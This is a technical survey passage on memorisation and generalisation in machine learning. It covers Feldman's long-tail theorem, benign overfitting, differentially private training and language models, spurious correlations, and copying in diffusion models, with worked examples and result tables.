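The earlier example with 20 training examples shows what τ₁ measures. On average, that training set had about six singletons from subpopulations with a frequency of 2.5% and ten from subpopulations that would almost never appear again. The expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation is therefore about 6/16 × 2.5%, or 0.9%. Mislabelling a singleton adds 0.9 percentage points to the test error on average, although the increase for any particular singleton is either 2.5 points or almost nothing.

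The proof has three steps:

1. The test error is a sum over all kinds. Each kind contributes its frequency times the chance that the model mislabels it.
2. Labels and frequencies are independent, and the model knows only the training data. Whether it mislabels a singleton therefore has no bearing on how common that kind is, so each mislabelled singleton adds τ₁ on average.
3. The best learner gets every kind in the training data right and makes the best possible guess about the others. No learner can do better on the kinds it never encountered, so errors on singletons add to the lowest achievable error.

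The full theorem also includes kinds that occur two or more times, each with its own expected frequency. The theorem holds for every possible training set, not just on average.

### The cost in a long-tailed dataset

In the earlier illustration from Feldman, 50,000 training examples came from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the learner guesses on every singleton.

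| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Singletons (17% of the training data) | 8,500 |
| Singletons mislabelled by guessing (90%) | 7,650 |
| Added test error for each one | 0.47/50,000 |
| Total added test error | 7.2 percentage points |

By the Good-Turing estimate, 17% of new examples belong to kinds absent from the training data. Guesses about those are wrong 90% of the time, so even the best learner has a test error of about 15%. Guessing on singletons as well raises the error to about 22%.

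Each singleton makes up 1/n of the training data, but the expected frequency of its kind is less than half that, because there are many very rare kinds and a few of them turn up once by luck. For a kind that occurs twice, the same calculation gives an expected frequency of about 1.1/n.

A learner has to fit all singletons because it cannot distinguish the useful ones from the useless ones. Failing to fit them raises test error substantially only if enough kinds have a frequency near 1/n. If every kind were either extremely rare or common enough to occur dozens of times, there could still be many singletons, but getting all of them wrong would add almost nothing to the test error.

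Standard bounds on test error do not capture the benefit of fitting singletons. A bound that does not use the prior has to hold even if every singleton comes from a kind too rare to affect test error, in which case fitting singletons gains nothing. Feldman shows that choosing how much to memorise by minimising such a bound would mean fitting no singletons.

### From fitting to memorising

The theorem is about fitting singletons, which does not always require memorising them. A near-optimal learner should fit both the finch and the penguin from the earlier example, but it needs to memorise only the penguin.

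To conclude that accurate learning requires memorisation, Feldman also assumes that learners cannot infer many of the singletons' labels from the other data. The labels might be arbitrary or follow a rule that is too hard for the learner to find. This assumption is the second step of the inference from near-zero loss to memorisation, so the theorem cannot support that step for a particular example.

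### Wrong labels and subpopulations

Feldman extended the theorem to data with some wrong labels. Not fitting a singleton then adds τ₁ times a margin to the error, where the margin is the probability that the observed label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose 20% of labels are replaced with a random choice among the ten classes. An observed label then has a 0.82 probability of being right and each alternative has a probability of 0.02, so the margin is 0.80. In the Zipf example, guessing on singletons would add 5.8 percentage points to the error instead of 7.2.

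The best learner also fits singletons with wrong labels, because it cannot distinguish them from correctly labelled ones. But if the other data make a different label more likely than the observed one, the margin is zero and the theorem gives no reason to fit the example.

A second extension deals with data such as photographs, which almost never repeat exactly, so getting one training picture wrong has no noticeable direct effect on the test error. Even changing a trained model's answers on all the training pictures, and only those, would ruin its training accuracy but leave its test accuracy intact.

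The theorem therefore requires a link between the model's answer on a training picture and its answers on the rest of the subpopulation. Feldman calls this link coupling and measures it with λ₁, a number between 0 and 1. When λ₁ is 1, the model's answers on new pictures from the subpopulation follow the same distribution as its answer on the training picture, and when λ₁ is 0, they may have nothing in common. The test error added by an unfitted singleton becomes λ₁ × τ₁, so a coupling of 0.5 would halve the added error in the Zipf example to 3.6 points.

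This version assumes that subpopulations do not overlap and that each has a single label. Coupling is perfect for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, if every picture is closer to its own subpopulation than to any other. Feldman also proved strong coupling for some linear classifiers with far more features than training examples. The argument extends to deep networks only by analogy with these simpler methods. Feldman and Zhang supported it more directly with experiments in which many memorised training pictures helped networks classify similar test pictures.

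Memorising a rare example might also help with examples outside its subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* analyses a model in which examples combine several features, some of them rare. In this model, a learner that fits all its training data recovers the common features and a significant share of the rare ones, so it can predict well on new combinations of these features.

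### Memorisation and the generalisation gap

The average memorisation score matches the expected generalisation gap, apart from the effect of training on one example fewer. An example's score is the accuracy on that example of models trained with it, minus the accuracy of models trained without it. Averaged over the training set, the first term is the training accuracy. The second term averages to the expected held-out accuracy, because each left-out example comes from the same source as the training data and is new to the models tested on it.

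A few rare examples can account for most of the gap. In the invented case below, 10% of the examples are rare and resemble nothing else in the dataset.

| | Share of data | Right when trained with it | Right when trained without it | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common examples | 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.018 |
| Rare examples | 10% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.089 |
| All | 100% | 0.99 | 0.883 | 0.107 |

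Suppose a second learner does not fit the rare examples and guesses instead, with a one in ten chance of being right. Its training accuracy falls to 0.901, which reduces the gap to 0.018 if nothing else changes, but its held-out accuracy is no better than the first learner's.

A model that doesn't fit the singletons in its training set could well have higher test error, because a new example may be of the same kind as one of them. The Zipf example shows this effect.

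| Learner | Training error | Test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every example | 0% | 15.3% | 15.3 points |
| Guesses on singletons | 15.3% | 22.5% | 7.2 points |

If the learner does not fit singletons, the gap halves and the test error rises by almost half. The remaining gap comes from kinds that occur twice. Leaving out one of the two examples makes the other a singleton, which the learner does not fit, so it can only guess the label of the example left out.

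A large gap therefore indicates a lot of memorisation but not necessarily overfitting. In this example, the learner with the larger gap has the lowest achievable test error.

### Benign overfitting

According to a rival account, fitting noise can be harmless without being useful. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler analysed this possibility for linear regression in 2019 and called it benign overfitting. Belkin and colleagues found related results for other methods.

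A simplified example shows how a model can fit random errors in its training examples with little effect on its predictions for new ones. Suppose a linear model has learned the real pattern in 100 training examples, but a random error remains on each. Every example also has a million irrelevant features, each randomly +1 or −1. The model can fit one example's error by multiplying that example's features by the error, dividing by a million and adding the result to its weights. The million small contributions add up to the full error on that example, but on a new example they nearly cancel, typically leaving about a thousandth of it. The adjustments for all 100 examples together change a new prediction by only about a hundredth of the typical error.

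The model has then memorised the noise in all 100 examples with almost no increase in test error. With only about 100 irrelevant features, it could still fit the noise, but it would need much larger weights, and its test error would be much higher.

This contrast is part of a pattern that Belkin and colleagues named double descent. As a model grows, its test error may first fall, then rise to a peak near the size at which the model is barely large enough to fit its training data, and then fall again. The classical warning about overfitting applies up to the peak, but many deep networks are well past that size.

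Feldman accepts that interpolation, or fitting the training data perfectly, can be harmless, but argues that this does not explain why the most accurate classifiers interpolate. For the problems in studies of harmless interpolation, learners that do not interpolate have guarantees that are at least as good. Yet the best classifiers on standard image collections fitted their training data almost perfectly, even when their test error was large. A built-in preference for simple models can explain which of the perfectly fitting models training will find, but not why the fit should be perfect.

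Another suggestion is that interpolation is a side effect of efficient training, because the usual training method converges faster when one model can fit every example. Feldman replies that networks fitted random labels almost as quickly as real ones. Nearest-neighbour methods and some combinations of decision trees also interpolate without using that training method.

The two accounts differ mainly in how much fitting one example affects predictions on others. In the regression example, fitting one noisy value hardly changes any other prediction, so coupling is close to zero and Feldman's theorem gives almost no reason to fit the noise. When similar examples share features that the model uses, fitting one changes the model's predictions on the others, which helps if the label is right and hurts if it is wrong.

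The same dataset can contain both examples that are useful to memorise and noise that is harmless to fit. In removal experiments on ImageNet, memorised pictures were more useful than random ones, which suggests that memorisation in image classifiers is not all harmless noise-fitting. But the experiments do not show that every memorised picture was useful.

In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed a small network that benefits from memorising apparent noise. Each example contains a signal shared by its whole class and a noise component whose pattern differs between classes. The network can classify new examples by learning the signal or, if the signal is weak, by memorising the noise patterns. In experiments with artificial data, the network had a relatively low test error even with almost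 no signal, as long as the noise patterns differed enough between classes.

### Storing irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem is about labels, but Brown and colleagues proved that an accurate learner may also have to store details of the inputs, including details irrelevant to its task.

The examples in one of their tasks might, for instance, have 1,000 yes-or-no features. Each kind of example has fixed values for 100 features, while the other 900 are random in every example. The learner has to identify the kind of a new example. If it has stored one earlier example of the same kind, the two will agree on about 550 features, compared with about 500 for unrelated examples. The number of agreements between unrelated examples typically varies by about 16, so the difference of 50 is usually noticeable.

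With a single example, the learner cannot determine which 100 features are fixed. If it stores only a random half of the 1,000 features, another example of the same kind will match on 275 of them on average and an unrelated example on 250, with a typical variation of 11. The difference shrinks from about three times the typical variation to about two, so the learner will make more mistakes. To be as accurate as possible, it has to store all 1,000 features, although 900 are irrelevant.

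More data removes this need. With ten examples of the same kind, the 100 fixed features agree in all ten, while only about two of the other 900 do so by chance. The learner can then discard almost all the irrelevant features.

Brown and colleagues express the general result in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

Any learning algorithm whose error is close enough to the lowest achievable must produce a model that contains information about its training set beyond what a full description of the data source provides. For a training set of n examples with d bits each, the amount of this information grows in proportion to nd. This is a constant fraction of the maximum, since the training set contains at most nd bits. For one task, the model must contain nearly all the information in a large set of singletons.

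The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which is unrealistic for language and images. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions to hold without that assumption. The result does not show that anyone could extract the stored details, but in experiments with artificial data, Brown and colleagues recovered singletons from both linear classifiers and neural networks using simple attacks that relied only on the models' answers.

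The original bound covers only kinds of example that appear once in the training data. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) addresses this limitation. According to *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026), the newer bounds show how additional data can gradually reduce the need to memorise, but that need also depends on how one defines memorisation and represents the model. For some other learning problems, randomly compressing the trained model avoids memorisation that otherwise seems unavoidable.

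### What private training guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect a trained model, so it offers a way to see what happens when a learner cannot memorise freely. For every possible set of outcomes of training, it requires that

Pr[outcome with the example] ≤ e^ε × Pr[outcome without it] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to limit its size and adds random noise to every update.

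Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. Suppose models trained without an example have a one in ten chance of predicting its label correctly. Private training with ε = 1 can raise this chance to at most 0.27 plus δ. At ε = 2.3 the limit reaches about 1, so it no longer restricts anything. Many experiments use an ε of 5 or 8, so the formal guarantee does not stop their models from memorising one of ten class labels. It is far more effective for a random nine-digit number, where ε = 5 limits the chance of a correct answer to about 150 in a billion plus δ, which is often around one in 100,000.

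For a very small ε, near-zero loss on a singleton becomes evidence against memorisation. If models trained with ε = 0.1 get a singleton right 99% of the time, models trained the same way without that example must get it right almost 90% of the time, so the other data must have been nearly enough to get it right.

Feldman calculated how much a limit on memorisation would raise test error for different groups. The calculation assumes ten classes, Zipf frequencies, labels that a model cannot predict from the other data, and memorisation scores of at most 0.5. Differentially private training with ε of about 1.8 would raise error by the same amounts.

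| Kinds in the group | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A smaller or more varied group thus pays more than twice as much for the same protection, because more of its examples are singletons.

### Private image and data classifiers

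Experiments confirm that private training sometimes hurts small groups more than large ones. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues removed about 90% of the 8s from MNIST and compared accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s. They used ε = 5 and tuned the settings separately for each method.

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Difference in accuracy between 2s and 8s |
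|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | 8.8 points |
| DP-SGD | 91.9% | 36.3 points |
| A variant that scales all gradients down together | 92.3% | 25.6 points |

The remaining 8s still numbered in the hundreds, so private training can reduce accuracy even for groups with far more than one example. But on two other datasets, about law students and employment, DP-SGD with the best clipping setting did not significantly widen the accuracy difference between groups, even though one of the datasets had a very small minority group. If the same patterns predict the answers for both groups, a model can learn them from the majority and depends less on memorising examples from the minority.

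Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of private training on atypical examples within classes. For their small network, they proved an upper limit on the training loss with two parts. One part shrinks towards zero as training continues. The other remains because of the added noise, and is larger for classes with fewer examples. They conclude that private training keeps the loss from getting arbitrarily close to zero, but an upper limit alone can't prove this, since the actual loss might be lower. Their conclusion that private training harms the long tail most needs the same caution, because it comes from comparing upper limits on test error.

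Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 support the second conclusion more directly. Models trained without differential privacy had nearly the same accuracy on typical and atypical test images, while models trained with it were clearly less accurate on the atypical ones.

### Private language models

VaultGemma, with one billion parameters and ε of at most 2, is the largest language model in these experiments to use private training from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested reproduced some passages.

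The privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's factual knowledge. It answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 answered 40%. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the individual claims. On science topics, about 40% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% for Gemma 2, which trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters. Privately trained models also spread their probability over more possible next tokens, so when they had failed to learn a fact, they often produced a false statement rather than leaving the fact out.

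Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, to measure how much repetition is required for learning under differentially private training. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. With private training at ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that occurred 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. The test used only five facts at each frequency, but it suggests that private training can block the learning of frequently repeated facts as well as the memorisation of singletons.

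The same effect is useful when the repeated information is sensitive. For each of four models, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports how many times an email address or phone number had to be planted before an attacker could extract at least half of the values planted that often. The researchers tested up to 50 copies.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping without noise | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
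|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The attacks recovered no values from any model trained with DP-SGD. The formal guarantee is much weaker, because it protects individual training examples. For a value that occurs in 50 examples, the effective ε is 50 times as large, or 250, which guarantees almost no protection. The evidence that DP-SGD protects repeated values therefore comes only from experiments with these models and attacks, and a stronger attack might still recover some of the values.

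## Experiments in which near-zero loss goes with good or poor generalisation

Fitting a rare example can lower test error, as Feldman's theorem shows, or do no harm, as in benign overfitting. But some models with near-zero training loss do very badly on new data. Whether fitting the example helps or hurts depends largely on how it changes the model's other predictions, which training loss does not measure.

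### Recombining pictures that occur once

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* describes a network trained to predict the sum of the labels of three pictures, mostly handwritten digits. The training set has 40,003 of these triplets. The researchers added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, and gave each one a different label from 0 to 9. Each character appears in training exactly once, and nothing else in the data reveals its label.

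Each test triplet combines two of the ten characters with a digit, a combination that never appears in training. The character pictures are the same as in training, so the test measures whether a network can reuse a stored label rather than whether it recognises a new drawing of the same letter.

Three of the four networks process each picture separately and then combine the results. The simplest, Sum, adds three outputs. The fourth, Cross-channel, treats the pictures as the colour layers of a single image, so it mixes them from the first layer. The losses below are squared errors in the predicted sum, not nats.

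| Network | Training loss | Test loss | Training loss with weight decay | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0004 | 0.18 | 0.0245 | 2.87 |
| Linear | 0.0004 | 0.17 | 0.0505 | 1.55 |
| 2-layer | 0.0010 | 0.14 | 0.0264 | 0.64 |
| Cross-channel | 0.0023 | 22.97 | 0.0375 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks have near-zero training loss, but the Sum network is typically off by about 0.4 on the test sums and the Cross-channel network by about 4.8. Always answering 11, the average correct sum in the test, would give a test loss of 16.7, which is lower than the Cross-channel network's.

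Suppose a training triplet contains a 0, a 1 and a character labelled 7, so the correct sum is 8. If the Sum network already assigns the correct values to both digits, it can fit this triplet only by assigning 7 to the character, which is also the right value in every other combination. The Cross-channel network can instead store the answer 8 for the whole triplet, which does not help when the character appears with other pictures.

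This explanation assumes that the Cross-channel network fitted the ten triplets with characters. That can't be confirmed from the training losses, because they appear to be averages over the whole training set, and at most ten of the 40,003 triplets contain a character. An average of 0.0023 allows a total squared error of about 92, so the network could have been off by 3 on each of the ten sums. For the Sum network, the low test loss is better evidence of memorisation than the training loss, because the network could not have got the test sums nearly right without storing the characters' labels.

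The paper attributes the higher test losses under weight decay to a lack of memorisation, but weight decay affects the whole network and may also have made it worse at reading digits.

A related experiment without Omniglot characters supports the conclusion about network design. The researchers varied the number of 9s in the training data from 100 to 550 and tested the networks on triplets containing new pictures of a 9. The networks that process pictures separately did well and improved with more 9s. The Cross-channel network did much worse.

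### Fitting a minority group without learning the rule

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds for most of the training data but does not determine the right answer. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied two image datasets with such patterns. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other colours, and most of the blond people are women. In Waterbirds, described earlier, most birds appear against the matching background. The smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, each make up about 1% of the training data.

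The researchers trained models of increasing size, weighting the examples so that every group counted equally. They recorded the highest error among the groups.

| Dataset and model | Highest group error, training | Highest group error, test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

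The larger models had lower average test error but did much worse on the smallest groups, even though they fit every training example from those groups. The large CelebA networks' average memorisation score on blond men would be about 0.6 or more, based on the relation between memorisation and the generalisation gap.

Yet the data contained a usable pattern, since the smallest CelebA network correctly classified at least 74% of new pictures in every group. A model could have learned to recognise blond men from the rest of the data, but the large networks learned something else from it. This complicates the second step of the inference from near-zero loss to memorisation, because whether a model needs to memorise an example depends on both what the other examples contain and what the model learns from them.

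Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards whichever solution requires them to memorise the fewest examples. They tested this on artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority. Each example had 100 noisy features related to the true label and 100 much clearer ones related to a spurious attribute, which matched the label only in the majority. A model could fit the data in two ways:

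- Use the spurious attribute and memorise the 300 minority examples.
- Use the true features and memorise the examples where noise makes them misleading. With the noise level in the experiment, that is about 16% of the data, or 476 examples.

Using the spurious attribute requires less memorisation, and large models did use it. Their error on the worst group levelled off at around 55%, while the best small model had an error of 28.5%. When the two groups were equally large, using the spurious attribute would have meant memorising 1,500 examples, and large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones. They also did better when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise.

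For a simplified linear model, Sagawa and colleagues turned this explanation into a proof. As in the earlier regression example, the model can use irrelevant noise features to memorise individual examples. Among all the solutions that fit the data, training selects the one with the smallest weights. If w is the list of weights, n the number of training examples, n_min the number in the minority, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants, then

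some solution that uses the spurious feature has ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ × n_min

every solution that uses only the true feature has ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ × n

When the minority is small enough, the solution that uses the spurious feature has the smaller weights. The theorem covers minorities of at most about one example in 2,000. Under these conditions, large models get at least two thirds of new examples wrong in at least one group, whereas a model without noise features can keep its error rate below one quarter in every group.

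### When fitting the exceptions stops further learning

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) explain how the same failure develops during training. Their example is a classifier trained to tell cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. As with Waterbirds, the classifier learns the background first, so its loss stays high on exceptions such as cows on sand.

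To reduce the loss on those exceptions, the classifier can either learn what a cow looks like or memorise the pictures. Once it has memorised them, further training on them changes it little, because the push an example gives towards its right answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier already assigns to that answer. At a loss of 0.69 nats, the push is half its maximum, and at 0.01 nats it is 1% of the maximum.

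Bayat and colleagues trained the same kind of model on artificial data with and without noise features unique to each example. In both cases, a spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time and was five times as strong as the true feature. Without the noise features, the model could not memorise the exceptions, the 10% of examples where the spurious feature did not match the label. The remaining loss on these examples eventually forced it to use the true feature, and it did well on new exceptions. With the noise features, the model reached zero training loss by memorising the exceptions and failed on new ones.

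They also proved a version of this result for linear classifiers in the limit of very large datasets. The classifier gets every training example right with or without the noise features. It also gets nearly all new examples right without them, but with enough of them it almost always predicts the spurious attribute, so it would be right about half the time on test data where attribute and label are unrelated. The theorem describes the classifier at the end of training, so the evidence that early memorisation removes the incentive to learn comes mainly from the experiment.

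In another experiment, Bayat and colleagues trained three models on noisy points from a smooth curve until each had a training loss below 0.000001. The models differed only in the strength of the features unique to each example.

| Strength of unique features | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | A jagged curve through the noisy points, which fails on new data |
| 0.0001 | The true curve, with a sharp spike at each training point |
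| 0.001 | Only part of the true curve, with the rest of the fit coming from the unique features |

The paper calls these three outcomes ugly, good and bad memorisation. "Good" is too strong, since fitting the noise neither helped nor harmed the model's learning of the curve. But the experiment shows that all three outcomes can occur with the same near-zero training loss.

### Rebalancing the data

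If large models memorise minority examples because that is the easier way to fit the data, changing the balance of the data should make them learn the true pattern. Sagawa and colleagues changed it by discarding examples at random until every group was the size of the smallest. In their artificial data, this would leave 600 examples, of which a model would have to memorise 300 if it used the spurious attribute but only about 95 if it used the true features.

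This left only 3.4% of CelebA, yet a large network trained on it had an error of 15.1% on its worst group and 11.1% on average. The best small network trained on all the data had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Giving minority examples more weight did not have the same effect on large models. In the linear analysis, weighting does not change which solution training reaches once a model can fit every example.

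Discarding examples in this way requires knowing which group each one belongs to. Bayat and colleagues avoid this by using held-out predictions. They train two networks on random halves of the data and have each network predict the examples it did not train on. These predictions then alter the loss of a new network:

loss = −ln softmax(f(x) + ln q(x)), taken at the right answer

Here f(x) is the new network's list of raw class scores, q(x) is the list of held-out probabilities, corrected for systematic errors, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Suppose the new network gives both classes the same score, which would ordinarily mean a loss of 0.69 nats. The loss falls to 0.11 if the held-out probability of the right answer is 0.9, as it might be for a waterbird on water, and rises to 2.30 if that probability is 0.1, as it might be for a waterbird on land. The new network therefore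 reduces its loss most by learning what the background fails to predict.

| Training method | Waterbirds, average accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| With held-out predictions | 90.4% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| With group labels for all training data | 90.2% | 86.5% | 93.1% | 88.3% |

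In these runs, the researchers still used group labels to decide when to stop training. Without any group labels, accuracy on the worst group was almost unchanged for both datasets.

They also estimated memorisation scores on Waterbirds with a method that avoids retraining. After ordinary training, the scores were higher for birds on the unusual background. With the altered loss, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups. These results fit the view that memorisation had hindered learning, but they do not prove it. Learning to recognise the birds reduces the need to memorise them, so the lower scores could be a result of better learning rather than its cause.

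Fazla and Hashemi select data using cumulative sample loss instead. A high value may reflect only an unusual background, so they train two networks in sequence and compute a cumulative loss from each.

The first network is meant to learn only the background. After each pass through the data, every example gets a new weight:

weight = e^(−loss / median loss)

An example with near-zero loss has a weight of almost 1, one with the median loss has 0.37, and one with three times the median has 0.05. This weighting increasingly focuses the first network's training on pictures it can already classify from the background. The second network trains with the logarithm of the first network's predictions added to its scores, as in Bayat and colleagues' method. This pushes it to learn about the birds.

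Fazla and Hashemi used the two cumulative losses, without group labels, to choose 10% of Waterbirds. An ordinary network trained on that subset had 11.33% higher accuracy on the worst group than one trained on the full dataset.

### Repeated passes and rare contexts

Each minority example in Waterbirds has one right answer that a better model could have found, but a rare context in language may have many valid continuations. Fitting the one in the training data can make the others less likely. Yu and colleagues studied this in the small language models described earlier. The models' lookup tables for two- and three-token contexts caused the gap between training and held-out loss to widen over repeated passes through the data.

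The gap was largest for rare contexts. For two-token contexts, it was roughly proportional to F^(−0.25), where F is the number of times the context occurred in the training data, so a context that occurred 16 times had about half the gap of one that occurred once. The researchers attribute this to continuations missing from the training data. When a context that occurred once in training appeared in held-out text, the next token differed from the one in training 79% of the time.

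Repetition makes this worse because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose "peckish heron" occurs once in the training data, followed by "waited", and the model gives "waited" a probability of 0.20 and "flew" 0.05. In an idealised update with step size η, training on this example raises the raw score of "waited" by η × (1 − 0.20) and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. With η = 1, the probability of "waited" rises to about 0.36 and that of "flew" falls to about 0.04. The ratio between them is then

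new ratio = old ratio × e^(η(1 − p(waited) + p(flew)))

This increases the ratio from 4 to 9.4. It rises again on every pass, although "flew" may be just as good a continuation. Feldman's argument for fitting singletons does not cover this case, because it assumes that all examples of a kind share one answer.

Models without the tables also train on the same text repeatedly, but their contexts share more weights, so training on one context can make alternative continuations more likely in another. The probability they gave to continuations that occurred only in held-out text rose from 0.013 to 0.06 over four passes. The tables give each context its own entry, so the model can sharpen its predictions for each context separately.

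Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the models at the start of the second pass. The table shows the results after 1,000 updates, almost three passes.

| Change | Gap (nats) | Held-out loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 5.30 |
| No table entries for contexts that occur at most 8 times | 0.77 | 4.12 |
| No table entries for contexts that occur at least 200 times | 2.82 | 6.06 |
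| Table rows reassigned to different contexts at the start of each repeated pass | 0.07 | 4.37 |
| Tables no longer updated | 3.45 | 5.56 |

Masking the entries for rare contexts removed most of the gap and lowered held-out loss, while masking those for common contexts did neither. Reassigning the rows also nearly eliminated the gap, so the gap depends on each context keeping the same row between passes. The row's contents can stop changing and the gap can still appear, because the rest of the network can still learn to use the row.

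Reassigning the rows produced the smallest gap between training and held-out loss, mainly by raising training loss to 4.30 nats. The resulting model therefore had a higher held-out loss than the one with masked entries.

After 20 passes, the model with both tables had a training loss of about 0.1 nats but a held-out loss of 12.8, worse than the 9.0 it would get by guessing uniformly among its 8,192 possible tokens. The same model without tables had a higher training loss, about 2.6 nats, but a much lower held-out loss of 3.6.

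These results come from a small model, mostly with one random seed, and the researchers chose training settings that produced a large gap. With 20 times as much text, the gap after three passes was only 0.22 nats. When they trained that model for five more passes on small datasets, the gap grew to 2.46 nats on more text from the original source, 0.92 on code and 0.68 on mathematics. The problem therefore matters more for fine-tuning than for a single pass through a very large dataset.

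### Copying while held-out loss falls

Rising held-out loss would have revealed the problem in the models with tables, but the same check fails for diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, they learn to remove noise added to real pictures, and their loss is the squared error on this task.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports experiments with six models trained on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures, each reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At intervals, the researchers generated 10,000 pictures from each model. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

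| Training pictures | Step at which copies first appeared | Highest share of copies reported |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,000 | 99.8% |
| 256 | 5,000 | 95.5% |
| 512 | 7,000 | 85.0% |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 19.9% |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 0.57% |
| 4,096 | 500,000 | 0.03% |

The paper's main text says copying reached 100% for every model except the one with 4,096 pictures, but the more detailed figures in its appendix, shown here, contradict this for at least three of the other models.

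Loss on held-out pictures fell throughout training for all six models, even as some of them began producing almost only copies. By that measure the models were not overfitting, so a rule to stop training when held-out loss began to rise would never have applied.

One possible reason is that the loss measures a different task from generation. A held-out picture with some noise added still contains information about the original, and a model may keep getting better at using that information. Generation starts from pure noise, so the model has to produce the whole picture and may reproduce one from its training set.

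To check that copying depended on training on the pictures, the researchers removed the ten most copied pictures from the sets of 128 and 1,024 and trained new models. The original models had lower losses on those ten pictures than the new models did. This difference grew quickly at first, levelled off, then grew again as copying approached its maximum.

The curvature of the loss around held-out pictures did change as the models memorised, first falling, then rising once copying was widespread. The researchers propose using curvature to decide when to stop training, but acknowledge that their criterion responds only after substantial copying. Curvature also did not predict which training pictures a model would copy most often.

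Repetition in these experiments was extreme. With 128 pictures per update, each training picture had contributed to well over 1,000 updates before the first copies appeared. The training method also affected the rate of copying. With 1,024 training pictures, a related method called flow matching reached 96.2% copies after 500,000 steps, while the diffusion model never exceeded 19.9%.

### Stored examples and general features inside a network

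All of these experiments use data from outside the training set to test whether a low training loss reflects memorisation or generalisation. In a simple enough network, the difference is also visible in the internal representation. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in 2023 with a toy network that compresses a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list.

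With only two internal numbers, each input becomes a point on a plane. The network can reduce its training loss by giving separate directions to individual training examples or to features that many examples share. To tell these apart, the researchers measured how much of the internal space each example has to itself:

D(i) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the internal representation of example i, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum is over all training examples. If five examples form a regular pentagon around the centre, each has a D of 0.4, an equal share of the two dimensions. If all five point in the same direction and have equal length, each has a D of 0.2. The same formula applied to feature directions measures how much space each feature has.

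A small set of training examples formed tidy geometric patterns and took up most of the space, while the features looked disordered. With many examples, the features took up most of the space. In between, neither took up much of it, and test loss reached a peak similar to the one in double descent. Only the networks that represented features did better than chance on new data.

With few examples, however, the training data can't show which description is correct. If there are fewer examples than features and the examples hardly overlap, treating each example as its own feature explains the data just as well and more simply. That solution counts as memorisation here because the researchers generated the data and knew the real features.

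In an extension by Adam Jermyn that repeated some training examples, a single network represented the repeated examples individually and also represented general features. A network can therefore memorise some of its training data and generalise from the rest. Researchers could tell the two apart because the network was tiny. In a large network, many features may share the same neurons, so researchers would have to separate the features before they could tell whether a direction represented one training example or a pattern found in many.
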